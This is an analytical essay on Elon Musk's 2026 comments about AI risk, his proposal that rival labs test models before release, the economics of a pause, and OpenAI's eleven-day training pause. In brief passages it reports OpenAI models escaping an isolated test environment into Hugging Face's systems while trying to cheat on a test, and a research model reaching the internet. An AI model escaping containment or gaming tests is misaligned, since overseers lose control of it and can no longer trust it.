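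He replied that the risk was "not zero" but that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He said that even if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. According to the summary printed with the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he maintains the figure of 10 to 20 percent. But in the transcript itself, when Minton Beddoes asked him directly, he talked about the heat death of the universe and neither confirmed nor withdrew the figure.

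He gave a similar account to Walter Isaacson, who published a biography of him in 2023, in the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders* on 20 October. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that Isaacson started the series partly to press the people building AI about its dangers. According to a Chinese transcript on TMTPost, a technology site, Musk told him that AI might threaten humanity's existence and that he couldn't prevent this, only take part or watch. He said taking part was more interesting and might let him steer AI in a good direction.

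The race that Musk describes in these interviews is mostly American. He helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and some of its staff left to start Anthropic. He now thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both sped up AI, which he hadn't intended. A Chinese version of the Economist interview on Sina quotes him as saying that other countries and teams would carry on if "we" stopped. That would be the second step of the China argument, but the statement isn't in his answer in the English transcript.

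In August, Musk gave Cursor's staff another reason to hurry. He said AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX has to build it before other companies do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it can't matter who builds an uncontrollable machine first. Who builds it first could matter if the builder shapes the machine's goals, and Musk told Isaacson that he would make his AI truthful and curious. But he would then need a reason to think SpaceX will do this better than its competitors, and he told The Economist that nobody he had met at one of them, Anthropic, had set off his "evil detector".

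### Rivals as examiners

Musk does have a plan for reducing the risk. He suggested it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, before Hassabis published a proposal of his own in July. Musk's version would work like this:

- The leading AI companies hold an informal call every week or two about safety and security.
- Before a company releases a model much more capable than anything available, its competitors get one or two weeks to test it for harmful effects. They use it over an internet connection and never receive the model itself.
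- The competitors report what they find, and the developer fixes it.
- If they consider the model very dangerous and the developer does nothing, they tell the government, which can limit the release.

With Isaacson, he shortened the test to one week and gave an example. If a competitor found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the developer would have to fix that before release.

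Musk has two reasons for choosing competitors to check models. They understand the newest models, and he doubts that an official without technical training can tell whether a model is safe to release. They also want to find faults, because they gain if a dangerous flaw delays a rival's launch, whereas an employee who finds one delays a colleague. Musk thinks new regulators would take too long to set up, and he told Minton Beddoes that even six months is a long time at the current pace.

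His evidence is a case from earlier in 2026, when the American government threatened export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos model over the risk of hacking. Musk said that Amazon had noticed the danger and called the White House. Amazon makes AI models, but it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. If Musk's account is right, the case shows that another company can spot a danger the government has missed. But it is poor evidence that hostile rivals make good examiners, because Amazon loses money when Anthropic can't sell its product.

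OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to Musk's plan in 2025 by briefly giving each other access to their models for safety tests, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes. The models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of the terms of use. This suggests that two companies can test each other's models despite a dispute, at least when no release depends on the tests.

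### False alarms, secrets and competition law

A competitor that gains from finding real dangers also has a reason to invent them. 席 (2026), in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, asks whether companies would use reviews to obstruct competitors, who would protect trade secrets, and whether companies have any right to decide which risks society should accept.

Obstruction depends partly on how many competitors have to object before anything happens. Suppose four companies test a model. Each has a 60 percent chance of finding a real danger, and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model. If they act independently, the results are:

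| Rule for acting | Real danger caught | Safe model held up |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 97% | 34% |
| Two companies must object | 82% | 5% |

Requiring two objections removes most false alarms but misses more real dangers. Musk didn't specify how many objections to require. Competitors may not act independently, since all four gain when the fifth is late. They could also go easy on one another, because each company that objects today will have its own model examined in a few months.

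Secrets are hard to protect even if everyone is honest. A week of testing shows competitors how good the next model is and roughly when it will go on sale. It also lets them collect answers to train their own models on. Strict limits on the number of questions would reduce this copying but make the tests less thorough.

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Sharing test results is probably defensible, but jointly deciding to hold back a competitor's product would invite a lawsuit. Musk's plan partly avoids this problem by leaving any ban to the government. Congress could also pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

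Musk compares the plan to the Motion Picture Association, the film industry group that rates films by age. The comparison gives him little support, because the raters are parents from outside the industry. Hassabis's proposal is closer to the film rating system. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as a standards body that would test models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both praised it.

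Musk's own company has been slow to cooperate on safety. xAI was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others share information about threats, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Even the Forum's members don't show one another unreleased models. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, which Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called "reckless". (xAI published one the following month.)

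Personal relations are another obstacle. In July, Musk said he would talk to Altman if he had to, for the good of the world. By October, he told Isaacson that things with Altman were too bad for that, though he was thinking of approaching Anthropic. Altman sounds more willing. *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying he would "of course" still work with Musk.

The plan's most serious gap is that it brings in competitors only a week before a model's release, too late to prevent the damage a model can do earlier. The day after the Economist interview was recorded, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal test.

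### Would Chinese companies take part?

Sina's headline has Musk saying that America and China should cooperate on regulation, which goes further than what he said in the interview. Minton Beddoes, not Musk, suggested that the two countries would need to work together. Musk thought the testing plan should probably include the Chinese companies that make frontier models. The last resort he described was for either Beijing or Washington to act on its own to limit a dangerous release. He would let Chinese and American companies examine each other's models, but he didn't propose a joint regulator or common rules.

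A Chinese developer might gain a good deal from joining. It would see the best American models early, and American approval could reassure foreign customers. Testing before release also matters more for its models than for most, because a company can't take back an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

The American side would be harder to persuade. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, and Musk's plan would give those companies authorized access before anyone else. Washington would also have to let Chinese engineers probe models that it considers useful for cyberattacks. A neutral laboratory could run the tests and report only the dangers it found, but then competitors would no longer do the testing, and both countries would have to trust the laboratory.

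### What a pause would cost

A lead of several months is long enough to allow a short pause, although proponents of the China argument equate any pause with surrendering the lead. A three-month pause uses up a third of the lead if China is nine months behind, and all of it if China is three months behind. China may also slow down, because it has less to copy when the leader stops releasing models.

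Whether the safety gained is worth the risk depends on three quantities, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if American companies rush and stay ahead, 6 percent if they pause and stay ahead, and 15 percent if China takes the lead. If *q* is the chance that the pause loses the lead, pausing is safer when

6(1 − *q*) + 15*q* < 10

which is true for any *q* below about 44 percent. If researchers learn less during the pause, so that it reduces the risk only to 9 percent, *q* has to be below 17 percent. Most of the disagreement is about these inputs. People who fear losing control of AI tend to think that a pause buys a lot of safety and that it matters little which country builds the machine. Those who worry most about the Chinese government put the third number much higher. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI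 Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI is China winning global dominance in it.

A pause can also be conditional, with each side stopping only if the other does. The 2023 letter that Musk signed called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, told the Carnegie Endowment's podcast *The World Unpacked* that America, China and other countries should work together to stop it. The third step of the China argument assumes that America stops alone, so the argument doesn't apply to his proposal.

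Compliance with Soares's proposal would be hard to verify. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model may not stand out from others. Inspectors would need access to the chips or their records, which both the American and Chinese governments would be reluctant to grant.

A group with more modest aims wants the means to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, including some senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

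### What Beijing wants

The second step, that China won't stop, is the one people most often assert without evidence. The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep AI under control. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The checks mainly cover political content, but a party that worries about what a chatbot says has even more reason to worry about AI that nobody can control. After a meeting with American senators in September 2023, Musk said he had discussed the dangers of superintelligence with senior Chinese officials on a trip to China, as Edgerton (2023) reported.

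China's priorities also differ from those of the American companies. The Metacast podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) contrasts America's pursuit of superintelligence with China's emphasis on practical and widespread uses, such as making up for a labor shortage. With those aims, China might give up the most dangerous research without losing much. It might also suspect that an American offer to pause was meant to keep it in second place, particularly while the United States restricts its supply of chips.

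Governments have taken a few small steps to cooperate on AI safety. In November 2023, China signed a declaration on AI risks with the United States and other countries at Bletchley Park in England. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither commitment required anyone to stop training a model.

Any discussion of AI between Donald Trump and Xi at their Beijing summit in May 2026 had not produced a system that Musk could point to in July, when he described two governments acting separately. Disputes over chips and rare earths also take up the leaders' attention, which leaves less of it for talks about AI safety.

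If Musk is right that China has a good chance of leading one day, America would do better to seek an agreement now than later. It has more to offer while it is ahead, and China has more reason to accept limits on the leader while it is behind. Musk doesn't draw this conclusion.

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause without waiting for its competitors. In mid-September, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Days later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

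*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

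An eleven-day pause is 4 percent of a nine-month lead and 12 percent of a three-month one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and American models still led the rankings in early December. This shows that a company can stop, fix a specific problem and continue without losing the lead to China, but not that a six-month pause would be safe. The competitor best placed to gain from the eleven days was Anthropic, another American company.

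EconTalk's episode *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) presents AI's builders as trapped in a race that none of them can pause. Like Musk's remarks, it confuses stopping the race with stopping one's own company. Musk can't stop the race, but he could stop SpaceX, as OpenAI stopped itself. He might reasonably object that this would achieve little, since SpaceX isn't in the lead.

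Altman doesn't support slowing AI development in general. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman thinks the benefits justify some harm, and that he and Anthropic still disagree about regulation.

### Six companies make the same promises

When one company spends time on safety, its nearest competitors can catch up. Common commitments reduce this problem. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September during OpenAI's pause, covered companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that these six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by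 31 January 2027.

SpaceX has therefore accepted outside auditors rather than the competitors Musk proposed as examiners. An auditor has less reason than a competitor to exaggerate a danger or steal an idea. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to keep the contract and may understand the newest models less well than Anthropic or Google would. Competitors could look for dangers while auditors check whether the developer has dealt with them.

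The accord is voluntary, its first deadlines concern oversight and not the speed of development, and all six companies are American. Most of the race that Musk describes is between these companies, and the accord can help each of them be cautious without losing as much ground to the others, but a Chinese company loses nothing by ignoring it.
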